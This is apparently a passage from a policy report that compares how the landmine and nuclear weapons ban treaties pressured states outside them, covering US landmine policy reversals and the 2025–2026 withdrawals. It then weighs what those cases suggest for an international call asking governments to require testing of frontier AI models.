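Recorded casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013 but have since climbed again. In 2025 these weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020, and about 84 percent of the victims were civilians. Roughly half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. The total is a poor measure of the treaty's effect because it includes casualties from shells and bombs that the treaty does not cover.

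### Whether the absent states changed their behaviour

The United States is the best case for influence on a non-member, and its policy has changed direction repeatedly:

- **October 1992:** It stops exporting antipersonnel mines.
- **2014:** President Barack Obama ends production and purchases, and limits use to Korea.
- **January 2020:** The first Trump administration permits production and wider use again.
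- **June 2022:** President Biden restores most of the limits.
- **November and December 2024:** Biden announces two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.
- **2 December 2025:** Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinds the 2022 policy.

In 2014 the Obama White House said it was looking for solutions that would "ultimately allow us to accede" to the treaty while still defending South Korea (DoD News, 2014). The treaty had a considerable effect on the United States even though it did not bind the country. Amnesty International USA wrote after the 2020 change that the United States had "functionally adhered" to several provisions without signing.

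But the American export ban came five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. Campaigners were already pressing governments in 1992, and their work probably explains both the ban and part of the treaty's success. The later limits are easier to connect with the treaty, because American officials used it as their standard.

The limits were also easy to remove because they rested on presidential policy. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* shows how the first Trump administration replaced Obama's policy with a memorandum. The Daily Herald reports that officials will decide on restrictions case by case under the 2025 policy.

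Other states outside the treaty have changed less, or have mainly changed what they say. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty. In 1997, 142 countries voted for it and 18 abstained; in 2024, 173 voted for it, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. More than a dozen countries voted for the resolution year after year and then joined the treaty, so a vote in favour can be a step towards membership. But the United States, India and Pakistan abstained again in 2024, and Singapore voted in favour while defending its right to acquire mines.

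Global Rift argues that the treaty made landmines shameful and that even the major holdouts largely avoided using them for years. This fairly describes the United States, but Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Shame seems to have restrained governments mainly when they had little military need for mines.

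### The five withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had argued in March 2025 that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes.

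The military case for withdrawal was weaker than these statements imply. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander said far more efficient weapons existed. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no need to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. The ministers may have known more by 2025, or they may have wanted to show resolve to Moscow and voters.

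In July 2025, Ukraine declared that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty during the war instead of withdrawing from it. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected it at a meeting in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

In all six cases, a state outside the treaty changed the behaviour of states inside it. Russia had accepted no limits, and its neighbours concluded that they could no longer risk keeping theirs. Finland and Estonia had voted for the UN resolution before they joined the treaty. Finland helped launch the call eight months after leaving the mine ban.

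### The nuclear ban

Supporters of the nuclear treaty hoped to repeat the success with mines. Governments adopted the nuclear treaty in 2017, and it took effect in 2021. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). That count includes countries that have signed but not yet ratified the treaty, and so are not legally bound by it. In late 2025, 74 countries were full parties.

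The nine nuclear powers have not joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and neither have the countries that rely on American nuclear protection, which are the other NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan. Twelve of the 20 countries that signed the call at launch are in this second group, including Norway and Finland. When asked to sign a ban on a weapon that guarantees its own security, Norway declined, much as the United States declined to sign the call.

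The treaty has so far had almost no effect on arsenals. Britain raised the ceiling on its warhead stockpile in March 2021, two months after the treaty took effect, and China has expanded its arsenal considerably. The last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026. The ban treaty's own members do not claim much progress on arsenals. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December, they expressed alarm at growing reliance on nuclear deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals.

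The treaty has had more effect on policy among its members than among nuclear-armed states, none of which is known to have changed its doctrine in response. At the conference, members agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

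Any effect of the treaty on countries outside it is most plausible in finance, but it is hard to isolate. The Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to stop investing in makers of nuclear weapons, although the Netherlands had cast the only vote against the treaty. Norway's state fund had excluded such companies more than ten years earlier, so an investor did not need the treaty to reach that decision. The governments that order the weapons can also pay for them without money from any particular pension fund.

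The comparison is a little unfair because the nuclear ban has been in force for less than six years, while Obama announced his mine policy 15 years after the mine treaty took effect.

### Why pressure worked better on mines

Stigma puts pressure on a government through people whose opinion it cares about. Mines injure farmers and children long after a war, and campaigners could show the victims to voters in any country. An army could also give up mines and use something else. Nuclear-armed governments believe their weapons have no substitute, and say these weapons are the reason nobody has attacked them. Members of the nuclear ban treaty reject that reasoning but have not persuaded the governments that rely on it.

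**Loss of markets** hurt mine makers because most of their potential foreign buyers joined the treaty and could no longer buy mines. A producer that sold only to its own army was affected much less, which may be why the remaining active producers are states with large armies or a war to fight. Nuclear warheads have no comparable export market.

**Pressure within NATO** favoured the mine treaty but worked against the nuclear one. Until the withdrawals, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the mine treaty, so American commanders had to plan operations with partners who could not help them lay mines. In 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against starting negotiations on the nuclear treaty.

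**Domestic politics** determined how long the mine treaty's influence on the United States lasted. Democratic presidents moved the country towards the treaty and Trump moved it away each time, although Biden also broke his own landmine policy to help Ukraine. An international agreement gives politicians a standard to adopt, but their successors can abandon it. The nuclear ban has had no comparable supporter in the government of any nuclear power.

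These mechanisms also reinforce each other. A weapon is easier to stigmatise once allies have given it up, and allies give it up more readily if they don't much need it. The low military value of mines therefore probably explains more than any single mechanism does.

### How far the comparison applies to frontier AI

Applying these lessons to the call means reasoning by analogy from only two cases, both about weapons. The analogy can suggest where pressure on the absent states might work, without showing that it will.

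| Point | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the agreement | Binding treaty | Binding treaty | Neither; the call is a statement |
| What outsiders would give up | The weapon | The weapon | Neither; companies keep their models but test them first |
| Who can make it | Many states and armed groups | Nine states | Nuclear weapons |
| Value to its owners | Modest | Very high | Nuclear weapons |
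| Detecting a breach | Mines leave victims and physical traces | Outsiders can detect tests and observe missile sites | Neither; it is harder |
| Foreign customers | Many, before the ban | Almost none | Landmines |
| Position of American allies | Nearly all joined | Nearly all stayed out | Landmines |

**Value** is the most discouraging similarity between frontier AI and nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders see frontier AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and they are unlikely to give up a lead because other governments disapprove. But the signatories do not ask them to give up that lead. A government can require tests and still have the strongest models in the world, whereas a nuclear power that joined the ban would have to disarm. The call is therefore much easier to comply with than the high value of AI might suggest, unless the tests cause long delays or keep a model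 off the market.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator who wants to check them has only a few to visit, whereas nobody could visit every workshop where an armed group makes mines. But a refusal by a government that hosts several of these companies matters much more than one country's absence from the mine treaty usually did.

The mine campaign had an advantage in **detection** that would be difficult to reproduce for AI. ICBL-CMC describes its research as civil-society monitoring based on public information, without formal inspections, and it covers countries that never joined the treaty. This is possible because mines leave physical evidence. When Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines in 2025, Cambodia maintained that they were old, but a British-based specialist could judge from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Photographs of a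 data centre would not show whether an AI company had skipped a test.

The signatories' best opportunity to influence AI developers is to set conditions on sales in their own markets, as the EU does, because this doesn't require the United States or China to agree. A developer would keep its foreign customers by agreeing to tests, whereas mine makers lost theirs altogether.

Germany, Canada and Australia, American allies that remain outside the nuclear ban, did sign the AI call. Their support could influence American officials as NATO's mine policy did, because working with partners under different rules is inconvenient day to day. It has not yet changed Trump's position. The pressure is weaker because Britain, Washington's closest ally, did not sign.

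A partial result like the American mine policy is therefore more likely than a signature. The White House Accord is already such a result, and a later administration could easily drop it. There is no evidence that the call produced the accord, just as the mine treaty did not produce the export ban of 1992. But a later administration could measure the accord against an international standard if the signatories had written one by then.

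This kind of influence is slow, which is a reason not to rely on it. A policy that took 15 years to win and could be reversed by one memorandum would be of limited use for models that companies replace within months. The signatories might also give way first. The Baltic states and Finland stayed in the mine treaty until they came to fear an attack by Russia, which is outside it. A European government that saw its industry or army falling behind American and Chinese AI could come under similar pressure to relax its tests.
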